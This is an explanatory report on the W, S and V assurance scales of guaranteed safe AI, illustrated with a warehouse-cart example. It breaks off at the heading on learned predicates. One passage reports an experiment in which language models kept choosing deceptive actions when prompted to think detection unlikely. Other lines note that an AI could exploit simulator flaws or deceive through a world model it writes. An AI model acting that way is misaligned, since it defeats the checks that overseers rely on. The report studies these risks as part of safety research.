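# Graded levels of assurance for the world model, specification and verifier in guaranteed safe AI

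## What is being graded, and why use grades?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to provide quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour, much as engineers calculate the load a bridge can bear. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and splits any such guarantee into three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, expressed in terms of the world model. The *verifier* is the procedure that produces the guarantee, by computing or at least bounding how well the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model.

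"The AI is safe with probability 0.999" is not yet a claim of this kind, because it doesn't specify what counts as safe or which description of the world the number is based on.

Ruling out harm requires a world model, meaning some account of what the system's outputs lead to, because most harm happens after the system produces an output, when somebody acts on it or a machine carries it out. Without a world model, a specification can only constrain inputs and outputs, for example by forbidding the software from sending a particular command or requiring it to answer within a set number of milliseconds.

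The rest of this report uses an invented example. An AI drives a cart around a warehouse, and part of the floor is an area where people walk. The cart must never enter that area. It starts ten cells away, and at each step it moves one cell further away with probability 0.8 or one cell nearer with probability 0.2. The example also assumes that the floor extends forever on the safe side, which will matter later.

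### The formal definition

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* turns the three parts into mathematics. In plain steps:

1. There is a *policy*, the rule by which the AI system picks its actions. For the cart this is the driving software.
2. There is a world model. For each state of the world and each action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The cart's state is its distance from the area, and for now the set has a single member, the 0.8/0.2 distribution.
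3. The specification gives every pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. A natural score for the cart is the probability that it never enters the area.
4. The verifier returns a set of values for that score.
5. Whoever is responsible has settled beforehand which sets are permissible. If the verifier's set is one of them, the system passes.

The cart is simple enough to score exactly. From any cell, its chance of ever reaching the next cell closer to the area is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and it can cause harm only if it does this ten times. The risk is therefore (1/4)¹⁰, a little under one in a million, and the score is 1 minus that. If the warehouse's risk limit is one in 100,000, the permissible sets are those that lie wholly between 0.99999 and 1, and the cart passes.

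Although the score is a single number, the verifier returns a set of possible values, because nobody will be able to compute the exact number for anything more complicated than the cart. For the warehouse, it is enough to establish that the score lies between 0.999995 and 1. If the verifier can only establish that the score lies between 0.9 and 1, the cart fails, even though it may be perfectly safe, because the verifier could not exclude an unacceptable risk.

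All of this depends on the verifier being *sound*, which means it is never wrong in the unsafe direction. A sound upper bound on risk is never below the true risk in the model. It is easy to lose track of the direction. Someone who works through the cart's first ten steps will find that it can roll straight into the area with probability 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. That is a correct lower bound on the risk, but the warehouse wanted an upper bound.

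Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though. A verifier that always returns the whole range from 0 to 1 is never wrong, but it is useless. The sets a verifier returns must also be narrow. The appendix allows for an "anytime" verifier, which users can stop at any moment and still get an answer, and which returns a narrower set the longer it runs.

### Probabilities, and sets of probabilities

In step 2 of the definition, the world model returns a set of distributions, rather than a single distribution, to represent a second kind of uncertainty.

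The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference between known and unknown probabilities with an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. A bet on red is risky, but its probability of winning is known to be 1/3. A bet on blue could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. This second kind of uncertainty, where no single probability applies, is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. One can handle it by considering a whole set of probability functions, one for each possible mix of marbles. Philosophers call this a credal set, and the lowest and highest probabilities it gives an event are the lower and upper envelopes.

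The cart has the same problem, because the 0.8 has to be estimated. Suppose engineers timed a few hundred runs and can only vouch for a figure between 0.75 and 0.85. The world model should then contain every distribution in that range. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the mathematics of such models, which treat the problem as a game between the AI system and an adversary called nature. The system chooses its actions, and nature picks the most damaging probabilities from the set. The usual step-by-step calculation of expected outcomes stays almost the same, but each step uses the worst distribution in the set. For the cart, nature picks 0.75 every time, so the risk becomes (0.25/0.75)¹⁰, or (1/3)¹⁰, which is about 17 in a million.

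That is over the limit of one in 100,000. The cart that passed before now fails because the world model more accurately reflects what the engineers know. The policy, the rule about the walking area and the verifier have not changed.

The set in the world model represents what people do not know about the warehouse, while the set that the verifier returns represents what it has not computed about the score. With unlimited computing power, the verifier's set would shrink to a point, but the engineers would know no more about the wheels than before.

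More measurement may or may not help the engineers. Uncertainty that further data could reduce is called epistemic, and uncertainty inherent in the system, such as the one-in-five chance of a slip, is called aleatoric. Suilen and colleagues warn that the set in a robust model does not necessarily represent epistemic uncertainty. If the floor is dusty on some days and clean on others, the range from 0.75 to 0.85 may reflect real variation in the warehouse, which more measurement would not remove.

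Weighting the possibilities by their likelihood is sometimes more sensible than assuming the worst. If there are good grounds for thinking that the true figure is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.6, the average risk is about 0.9%, whereas the worst case is about 1.7%. Suilen and colleagues describe methods of this sort for cases where the likelihoods are known, such as a drone flying in weather for which there are historical records, and they note that ignoring known likelihoods can make the results overly conservative. But for a situation with no track record, the weights would have to be made up, and the average would be a precise number with no evidence behind it. The set of possible values is then the more truthful description.

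### Conservative models, and what happens outside the model

A set of distributions also lets a simplified model support a claim about a complicated system. Call a world model *conservative* if it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If the real cart's behaviour always falls somewhere in the range from 0.75 to 0.85, then 17 in a million is an upper bound on the real risk as well as on the risk in the model, even though the model omits details such as the wheel bearings. Engineers build conservative models deliberately, as Suilen and colleagues explain, by grouping many detailed states into one coarse state and widening the probability ranges until the coarse model covers every detailed case. A guarantee proved for the coarse model then also holds for the detailed system.

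The drawback is that a wide enough model can't support any useful guarantee. Extending the cart's range down to 0.6 gives a worst-case risk of about 1.7%, but extending it to 0.5 raises that risk to 100%, because a cart that drifts neither way will eventually wander into the area. That last model is very conservative, but relying on it would mean keeping every cart switched off.

A model can also fail to be conservative because it leaves something out, even if its numbers are cautious. The warehouse model has no walls, and in the model, the probability that the cart ever enters the walking area is one in a million. If the real warehouse has a wall a hundred cells out and the cart runs forever, it is certain to enter the area eventually, because each time it drifts out to the wall it gets another chance to come back. Even a careful verifier would not have caught this, because the wall is missing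 from the model. The expected wait is far longer than the age of the universe, so this is not a reason to worry about carts, and a rule about one working day would have avoided the problem.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) raise this point as an objection to the formal definition itself. They argue that if the world model is wrong in kind, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality. Their evidence is about agents that act on mistaken beliefs. In one experiment, they offered language models a choice between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 points if undetected and minus 100 if detected. Deception therefore has the higher expected score only when the chance of detection is below 0.45. Models prompted to regard detection as very unlikely kept deceiving nearly every time, even as the real chance of detection approached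 1 and they repeatedly saw their deception fail.

The logical point is correct, and it is the most important qualification on any claim of this form, but the experiment supports it less directly than it may seem to. The experiment shows what happens when the *agent* has a bad model of the world. The world model in the definition belongs to the verification, and people can build and inspect it separately from whatever the agent believes. A verifier using a decent model of the detection rate could reject a policy based on the agent's false beliefs, so the problem arises when the verifier's model has the same error.

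Xu and colleagues also object that the definition checks a fixed policy against a fixed model, and so misses what a system may become as it learns. They would instead require that none of the behaviours a learning agent could settle into is unsafe. This requirement is stronger, and probably better for systems that keep learning after deployment, but it differs less from the definition than they suggest. A policy can be a rule that maps the whole history so far to the next action (the general definition that Suilen and colleagues use), and such a rule can include its own learning, though it is then much harder to verify. The requirement Xu and colleagues propose also needs a world model, because working out where the agent will settle requires a description of how the environment actually responds to it.

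### Why grade the parts

A weakness in the world model, the specification or the verifier can undermine the safety claim even if the other two are sound. A flawless proof is worth little if the world model is bad, and so is a superb world model if verification consists only of spot checks. Each part can also be built with very different amounts of rigour, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each on its own scale. A system's three grades can be written as a triple, such as (W3, S3, V9).

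| Part | Scale | At the bottom | Further up | Towards the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | W0 to W5 | none | learned simulators; causal models that experts audit | models proved faithful to physics |
| Safety specification | S0 to S7 | none | informal or learned human judgement | explicit formal definitions of harm |
| Verifier | V0 to V10 | none | tests; sampling | finite-time bounds; proofs |

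The numbers are ranks and nothing more. V10 is not twice as good as V5, and W3 has no particular relation to S3.

One reason to use grades is that powerful AI systems may arrive before the most ambitious research succeeds. If the field demanded full proofs over a physically faithful model, it would have nothing to offer until that research succeeded. The paper argues for a portfolio of methods that lets developers use the strongest existing version of each part whenever the need arises, and replace it as better ones become available. Developers then need a way to tell which version is stronger, and a way to describe systems that have only some of the parts or weak versions of all three. The paper later sorts combinations of levels into green, yellow and red classes.

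The scales rank approaches by how much safety each would grant "if successfully implemented". They don't account for how likely an approach is to succeed, so one that nobody will ever get to work can rank above one that engineers could finish next year. Someone deciding where to spend a research budget therefore also needs to estimate each approach's chance of success.

Most of the disagreement is also about the odds. In the forum discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' announcement of the paper, one sceptic thought it very likely that building an interpretable world model with enough predictive power would be unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. In this view, conservatism would not solve the problem. If an AI writes software, for example, the world model has to tell code with a hidden security hole from code without one, and if it cannot, the cautious response is never to run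 any code. The problem is the same as for the cart with a range down to 0.5, and here narrowing the range may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

The paper's defenders replied that the model only has to predict the variables that the specification mentions, within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate, and a proof that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer might likewise need only a fairly simple model. The sceptic answered that the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything that happens between the AI's outputs and their effects, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world.

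Each seems right, but about different specifications. "Never enter this area" needs a model of a cart and a floor, while "never cause serious harm to anyone" needs a model of nearly everything. How hard it is to reach a given W level therefore depends on the specification, and grading each part on a separate scale doesn't capture that dependence.

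## How much can the model of the world be trusted?

The lowest and highest levels on the scale for world models, W0 and W5, both have no model, but for opposite reasons. The levels in between differ mainly in how the model was made and who has checked it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines each level in only a sentence or two, so it takes some work to see what a level would require of an actual system.

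### W0 and W1: no model, and a model nobody can read

At W0 the system still depends on assumptions about the world, but they are implicit in the training data and in the way engineers built it. In model-free reinforcement learning, for example, the system tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that were rewarded, without learning to predict what an action does. A W0 cart would have learned to drive by trial and error in the warehouse, perhaps only on days when the floor was dry. Its safety would then depend on an assumption that nobody had written down, that the floor is dry.

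At W1 the model is a trained black-box simulator. For the cart, this could be a neural network trained on footage from its camera. Given the current picture and a series of wheel commands, the network generates a video of what would follow. Someone could generate a thousand videos and count how many end with the cart in the walking area, but nobody could find the chance of a slip by inspecting the network.

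Robotics researchers now build many simulators of this kind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted a video generator, Veo 2, to predict what four cameras would show as a two-armed robot moved through a given sequence of poses. The team ran eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in the simulator and in reality, and people scored each eight-second episode as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then changed the background, added distracting toys or swapped in unfamiliar objects. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The simulator also exposed some real hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated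 robot touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props.

Newer simulators do better on this measure. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard across eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions.

These figures are very good for choosing between policies, but they aren't enough for a safety guarantee. The correlation would be 1 even if a simulator reported every failure rate at a tenth of its true value. Averages can also hide poor individual predictions. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best of several simulators had a mean accuracy of only 74% when predicting whether a particular attempt would succeed. That study used different tasks, and some of the errors may come from the model that judged the videos, so the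 numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a simulator can be wrong about a quarter of the attempts and rank the policies correctly if its errors largely cancel out.

The correlation may also depend on which policies the researchers tried. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. In one video from the Veo simulator, for example, an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Optimising an AI system against such a simulator would reward it for finding these flaws.

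Veo's underestimates of success give little reassurance about safety. Nobody has shown that it always errs in that direction, and failing to pick up a block is a different kind of failure from hitting someone.

### W2: a machine-learned source of causal models

At level W2, the world model is a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it assigns enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.

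A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables influence which, and rules for calculating each variable's value, or the probabilities of its possible values, from the variables that point to it. Unlike an ordinary statistical model, it represents the effects of interventions. Suppose the warehouse staff switch the cart to slow mode on dusty days. Slow carts will then slip more often than fast ones in the logs, and a purely predictive model would make driving faster look safer. Using a causal model in which dust influences both the speed setting and the slipping would prevent this mistake.

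A W2 generator for the cart would spread its credence over many such models. The engineers know that dust causes slips, so they would check that models with an arrow from dust to slips get a decent share of that credence. This test can reveal that the generator has missed something people know, but not something they have missed too. If no engineer has thought of the wall at the far end of the warehouse, no human-made model in the test will contain it.

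Credence is spread across models because machine-learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. Bayesian inference deals with this by keeping every model that fits the data and weighting each by how well it fits. However, the number of possible causal diagrams grows very fast with the number of variables, from 25 for three variables to 29,281 for five and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible.

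Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, trained a neural network on many artificial causal systems to approximate the answer. The network learned to predict the effect of an intervention on a system directly from observations of it. With two variables, where the exact Bayesian answer is available, the network's output converged to it as the amount of data grew. With 20 to 40 variables, the network did better than every other method they tested. At 40 variables it scored 665.8 and the next best method scored 683.0, on a measure where lower is better because it penalises giving low probability to what actually happens.

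The same experiments also show the limits of Bayesian averaging. A model can converge to the Bayesian answer without converging to the truth, because several causal diagrams may fit the observations equally well. When Dhir and colleagues hid a variable that influenced both the cause and the effect, the error levelled off above zero however much data they added. The network also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of mechanism (608.3 instead of 527.9), although training on both kinds almost eliminated the difference. On real measurements of 11 proteins in cells, it tied with the best rival (998.9 against 1000.9, with margins of error above 100).

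They found that in a two-variable case where observation alone could not show the direction of the arrow, as few as five data points from interventions reduced the error. Engineers could intervene in a similar way by setting the cart's speed at random on some runs, whether or not the floor is dusty.

Without experiments, causal conclusions depend on assumptions. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), an introduction to networks of this type, sets out the usual ones. The most important is ignorability, which requires that among cases that look alike in the recorded data, those that received a treatment don't differ systematically from those that did not. If the cart's logs leave out the dust, ignorability fails, and a longer log won't help. Nobody can test this assumption in practice, as Stith and colleagues point out, so someone who knows the warehouse has to judge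 whether it holds.

It is also doubtful whether the network of Dhir and colleagues would qualify as W2. It avoids the impossible calculation by averaging over causal models without representing any of them explicitly, so there is no credence in a particular model for people to check. The theoretical properties of methods that use a network for the whole causal problem are also poorly understood, according to *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025), as are those of methods based on language models.

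### W3: causal models that experts have fully audited

At W3, human domain experts have fully audited the causal model, or the distribution of models if there are several. Machine learning may have helped to generate it. A well-reviewed epidemic simulator roughly fits this level, as does the kind of model that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes for self-driving cars, a probabilistic program that describes the other road users, the road layout and the weather, with some parts written by specialists and others learned from data.

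The W3 model of the cart would be a page or two of code with a reason given for every number. For example, the range from 0.75 to 0.85 comes from the timed runs, and the figure for dust comes from the cleaning schedule. An auditor who has worked in warehouses would probably notice that the model leaves out the walls.

All of this takes expert time, but language models can now save much of it by writing the program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, explains that this is better than asking a language model to predict each next step, because people can inspect, rerun and verify the code without relying on the model that wrote it.

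Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and records of five sample plays of each. The model wrote a Python program for each game, and automatic tests compared the program with the sample plays and returned any errors to the model for correction. Lehrach and colleagues then checked the programs on 10,000 moves from new plays. For the five games in which players see everything, such as Connect Four, the programs were correct. For four of the five games with hidden information, they were at least 98% accurate. For the fifth, gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, accuracy was between 75% and 79% even after 500 calls to the model.

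Those results came from sample plays that revealed the hidden cards. When the sample plays showed only what one player could see, the programs became much worse at working out what was hidden. The share of correct reconstructions fell from 100% to 67% for a bargaining game and from 54% to 10% for gin rummy. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones would presumably do better at gin rummy. But the difficulty of modelling what nobody has observed is more basic, and for most of the world, the available data is closer to one player's view than to a full record of the game.

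High accuracy can also be misleading. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a small board game with an added rule that the side with more material wins if the game reaches its length limit. This rule decides only 2.5% of randomly played games, but about half of competently played ones. A program without the rule passed its acceptance test on random games with 100% accuracy, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions the game-playing software later examined. Yet a hand-made equivalent of the incomplete program scored only 0.404 per game over 4,800 games, where a player with the correct rules would have scored 0.495.

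The expected damage follows a simple formula:

danger = (cost of lacking the rule) × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

Here rarity is the chance that one random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. With a rarity of 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule about 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it about 8% of the time. If only one random game in 10,000 triggered the rule, 100 games would miss it 99% of the time. The warehouse wall is an even worse case, because it is so far out that no number of fifty-step logs can include it.

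Showing the language models more examples did not repair the program, even when the examples showed the missing rule in action. In every condition Aguilar Martín tried, the models translated the rules they were given but did not infer the missing one. Adding the rule to the written description worked better. This favors W3 over W2, because someone who knows the game will notice that a rule is missing, but testing on random games probably won't reveal it. The experiments used GPT-5 family models, and stronger ones may be better at inferring rules, but they would still need some evidence that the rule exists.

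*Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) contains a similar lesson from robotics. An AI agent first writes a small code model of its task, including the expected effect of each action, and then writes checks to detect when something has gone wrong. The checks were worth acting on only after the agent had tested them against failures it caused on purpose.

How much of the modelling experts should hand over to AI is a matter of judgement. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's contributing authors, argues against automating it fully in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, because any mistakes or deliberate deception by the AI that wrote the model would carry over into the guarantee. She would have narrow AI systems suggest edits and generate counterexamples, while people remain able to audit the result. This is easy for a model of a board game or a cart, but "fully audited" would be a very strong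 claim for a model with a million lines of code.

### W4: models proved faithful to physics

At W4, someone has formally proved that the world model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. The paper defines "sound abstraction" in a footnote.

An abstraction links each state in a detailed description of a system to the states in a simplified description that can stand for it. We can get from a detailed state to a simplified outcome by letting the detailed system take a step and then simplifying the result, or by simplifying first and then letting the simplified system take a step. The abstraction is sound if the second method allows every outcome the first can produce. In the paper's symbols, *f* is the real dynamics, *a* is the abstraction and *g* is the simplified dynamics, and *f* followed by *a* must be contained in *a* followed by *g*.

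In the cart example, suppose each cell of the floor is either clean or dusty. The cart moves nearer to the walking area with probability 0.1 on a clean cell and 0.3 on a dusty one. The simplified model includes the cart's distance from the walking area but leaves out the dust. Half the steps in the engineers' logs were on dusty cells, so the average chance of moving nearer was 0.2. The engineers consider two versions of the simplified model, one that fixes the chance at 0.2 and one that allows any chance up to 0.3.

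| Real state | Real step, then leave out the dust | Allowed if the chance is exactly 0.2? | Allowed if the chance is at most 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells away, clean | 9 cells away with probability 0.1, otherwise 11 | No | Yes |
| 10 cells away, dusty | 9 cells away with probability 0.3, otherwise 11 | No | Yes |

The same holds at every other distance, so the interval model is sound and the point model is not, even though 0.2 is the correct average. (The footnote gives each simplified state a single distribution. The example uses a set, as the paper's formal definition of a world model allows.)

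The difference matters because the dust may have moved since the engineers collected their logs. The point model still puts the risk at about one in a million. If clean and dusty cells alternate, the true risk is (1/21)⁵, or about one in four million, which the point model overestimates. If the ten cells nearest the walking area are all dusty and the rest are clean, the true risk is about 134 in a million, and the point model underestimates it by a factor of more than 100. The interval model gives an upper bound of (3/7)¹⁰, or about 209 in a million, which is correct in both cases. That bound is about twenty times the warehouse's limit, so the cart fails with this model. For the cart to pass, the engineers would have to put the dust back into the model or sweep the floor.

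So far this only relates one model of the cart to a slightly more detailed one. W4 requires the chain to continue down to fundamental physics: from dust and wheels to friction, from friction to molecules, and so on. The paper calls this approach "very ambitious" and expects the amount of computation to be one of the main problems. It suggests building the model in layers and proving each layer faithful to the one below, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Physics is unfinished, but the paper argues that current theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay inside them.

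Engineers routinely use abstractions without such proofs. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and adding three springs to the model represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. As she notes, there is no certified bound on the error of those springs, so the simulation was not W4 even though it succeeded.

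### W5: every possible world

At W5 there is again no world model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world. Some properties of software do, such as a sorting program putting any list in order, which can be proved without relying on any fact about the warehouse. Formally, W5 amounts to a world model that returns every probability distribution, which makes it the most conservative model possible.

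At this level, the cart's software can satisfy "never send a command for more than one metre per second, whatever the sensors report", but not "never enter the walking area", because in some possible world somebody pushes the cart into it.

The paper suggests W5 for sensors in a remark about mixing levels within one system, with stronger models for the engineered parts and weaker ones for the social parts. This is odd, because a distance sensor is useful when its readings are close to the true distance, and that doesn't hold in all possible worlds. It depends on the sensor's optics, the temperature and whether the lens is covered. A proof from physics that the sensor works under stated conditions would be W4. The remark makes more sense if it means that the rest of the system must be safe whatever the sensor reports. This is a legitimate requirement, but a cart that can't rely on its distance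 sensor at all can't determine its position, so the safe policy would be to stay parked.

### Is the order right?

The paper's placements suggest that the top of the scale is not quite settled. It puts world models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft and self-driving cars, at "Level 4 or 5". They can't be at W5, which by definition has no model. Few of them could be at W4 either, because aircraft engineers validate their models against wind tunnels and flight tests rather than deriving them from particle physics. Epidemic simulators, which the paper mentions in the same passage, are even further from physics. W3 fits these models much better. The paper probably places them higher because it holds that manual modelling gives people the best understanding of a model's assumptions. That view is plausible, but W4 requires a proof by definition.

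The definition of W3 also doesn't require the model to be conservative, though that seems essential. It requires an expert audit, but a cart model with the point value of 0.2 could pass a full audit and count as W3, even though it is the interval model that gives a correct bound. Soundness first appears in the definition of W4. The paper's general definition does call for conservative models where feasible, but a W level alone doesn't show whether the model's errors are on the safe side. Anyone who reports a W3 model should state that separately.

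The scale ranks models higher if people can read and check them, but these models don't always predict best. Where the dust collects may depend on forklift routes, humidity and the shoes people wear, and a neural network trained on years of footage might predict slips far better than any program an expert could audit. The network would be W1 and the program W3. This order is still right for a safety guarantee, because auditors can widen the program's ranges until they are confident that they cover the real cart's behavior, and nobody knows how to do the same for the network. But the ranges may then be so wide that nothing can be approved.

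From W0 to W4, the scale is a reasonable ranking of how hard it would be for a false assumption to go unnoticed. W5 doesn't really continue that ranking, because a system reaches it when the claim about it is so narrow that it needs no assumptions about the system's surroundings.

### The model is not the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic whose objections Ammann's post quotes and answers, doubts that any level on this scale can support a guarantee about physical events. He argues that proofs will at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers obtained a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer.

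His second objection is that even a perfect set of physical laws predicts nothing without the initial conditions, which for many systems nobody can measure in enough detail. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes part of this. It says that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone, and that people must infer such facts from data, with suitable caution.

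Ammann replies that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees gives no particular temperature, but it is correct if the temperature does stay below 50, and that may be enough for the safety claim. Similarly, a model that predicted a single future would need complete data on the starting state, but a model that allows a set of futures can also start from a set of states.

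The cart example supports her view, within limits. If the cart's distance sensor can be wrong by one cell, the engineers assume that the cart starts nine cells away, and in the simple 0.8/0.2 model the risk rises from about one in a million to about four in a million, still under the limit of ten in a million. If the sensor can be wrong by two cells, the risk is about 15 in a million, which exceeds the limit. The engineers can therefore work with an imperfect measurement if they have a fairly tight bound on its error.

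For the virus, Ammann proposes a narrower question, which is whether it can enter human cells. One could pair every protein that the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect a person, and showing this doesn't require simulating a whole body. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that it is beyond current capabilities. It also doesn't cover viruses that attack crops, so it bounds only one kind of harm.

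Her reply is logically correct and refutes the claim that a simplified model can't support a guarantee. The rest of Dickson's objection is about evidence, namely how anyone knows that the temperature will stay below 50. That evidence could be a proof from physics, an expert's judgement or a pattern in past data, which correspond roughly to W4, W3 and W2. Showing that the real system stays within the model is then harder than proving things about the model.

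The paper gives two other replies. The first is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, but it supports writing assumptions down more than it supports the strength of any particular guarantee. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be in a world that can be predicted well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be so, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, where it would be W1 at best.

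Ammann and the paper also recommend a runtime monitor, a component that watches the deployed system for signs that the world model's assumptions have failed and then hands control to a simpler backup. The cart's monitor could stop the cart after five moves nearer in a row, with half of its ten cells left. If the chance of moving nearer is really at most 0.3, five such moves in a row should happen no more than 0.24% of the time. The monitor would still sometimes stop a cart that is working properly, because a cart that runs all day makes many moves. A monitor also can't help with an error that shows up only at the moment of harm.

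### Modelling people

Human behaviour is the hardest thing to put into a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a readable and highly accurate model of a person would itself be a general artificial intelligence, and expresses doubt that anyone can build one. The paper instead proposes nondeterminism, in the computer science sense. The world model lists the things each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier must establish safety for every one of them.

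This can work well. Suppose the cart shares the floor with people, and the specification is that it must be stationary before it touches anyone. It travels at one metre per second at most and can stop within half a second, so it rolls no more than half a metre while braking. Assume that nobody in the warehouse moves faster than three metres per second, so a person covers at most one and a half metres in that half second. If the cart brakes whenever someone comes within two metres, it will have stopped before any contact. The model needs only an upper bound on how fast people move, which is easy to audit, and doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

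The method depends on finding a limit that is both true and tight enough to be useful, and for many human reactions there isn't one. A person might do almost anything after reading a message, so a verifier that had to allow for every possible reaction would never approve a message. Ammann accepts this and considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, and for any problem that depends on what individuals do unless their actions average out over a large population. She sees better prospects in areas such as electrical grids and supply chains.

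## How much of safety does the specification capture?

The cart's rule is meant to keep people safe, but it protects only the part of the floor where they are supposed to be. If somebody steps over the line to pick up a dropped glove, the cart can run them over without breaking the rule. Leaving people out of the rule makes it easy to write and makes the world model easy to build.

A specification can fail because it is too vague for a verifier to use, or because it is exact but omits something important. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades both problems on a single scale from S0 to S7, which makes parts of the scale hard to interpret.

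| Level | Kind of specification | The cart's rule |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | None |
| S1 | Human judges' intuitions and preferences | Supervisors watch the cart and decide whether it looks safe |
| S2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Don't endanger anyone", as a language model understands it |
| S3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The cart never enters the walking area |
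| S4 | Logic with learned neural components | The cart never moves while touching anything that a neural network classifies as a person |
| S5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | The same, with a readable definition of "person" |
| S6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | The cart never harms anyone, with a formal definition of "harm" |
| S7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | The cart does what people want in every situation |

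### S0 to S2: no formal rule

At S0, nobody has written down what would count as a failure. A language model trained only to predict text is an example.

At S1, a pool of people judge the system by their intuitions and preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer, roughly fits this level. Supervisors watching the cart would object if it brushed past someone on either side of the line, so their judgement covers far more than the rule about the walking area. But they can only judge what they have seen, and they may disagree about how close the cart can safely come to a person.

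An S2 specification is in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it. The cart's planning software could submit each route to a language model along with the instruction "Don't endanger anyone". The language model might well reject a route that ends with the cart parked across a fire exit, although the rule about the walking area would allow it. A score from a language model could even satisfy the paper's formal definition, which only requires a number between 0 and 1. But nobody can work out what score it would give in a situation they haven't tried, or be sure that rewording the description of a route wouldn't change the score.

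### S3: exact rules about a few things

At S3, people write formal rules by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. The paper's examples of tasks with simple specifications include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in permitted locations. The cart's rule can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

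P≥0.99999 [ □[0,8h] ¬area ]

- **area** is true whenever any part of the cart is inside the walking area.
- **¬** means "not".
- **□** means "always".
- **[0,8h]** limits "always" to the eight hours from the start of the shift.
- **P≥0.99999** means that what follows in the outer brackets has a probability of at least 0.99999.

In English, the cart must have at least a 99.999% chance of staying out of the walking area for a whole shift. The time interval comes from signal temporal logic, where "always", "eventually" and "until" can each have a time interval attached. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a method for translating English into such formulas, uses these timed operators.

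Rules like this can express things that reinforcement learning reward functions typically can't. The paper also requires the score to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and gain nothing by optimising further. A cart rewarded for every extra metre between itself and the walking area could always raise its score by moving further away.

Exact rules are easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose that after an alarm the cart must stay stopped until someone resets it. The obvious formula is □(alarm → (stopped U reset)), where → means "if … then" and U means "until". *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses the same English word for U. Most readers would accept the formula, but the standard U also requires the reset to happen eventually, so a cart that stays stopped after an alarm still violates the formula if nobody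 ever resets it.

Engineers can sometimes widen an S3 rule without defining anything difficult. The rule "The cart never touches anything while moving" protects people without requiring a definition of a person, but it would also forbid the cart from pushing through the plastic strip curtain at the entrance to the cold store.

The paper also recommends stating rules for the whole system. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but "the car never hits a pedestrian" is easy to state if the world model contains the pedestrians' positions. The rule works only if the world model already distinguishes people from other objects.

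### S4: "person" as a learned predicate

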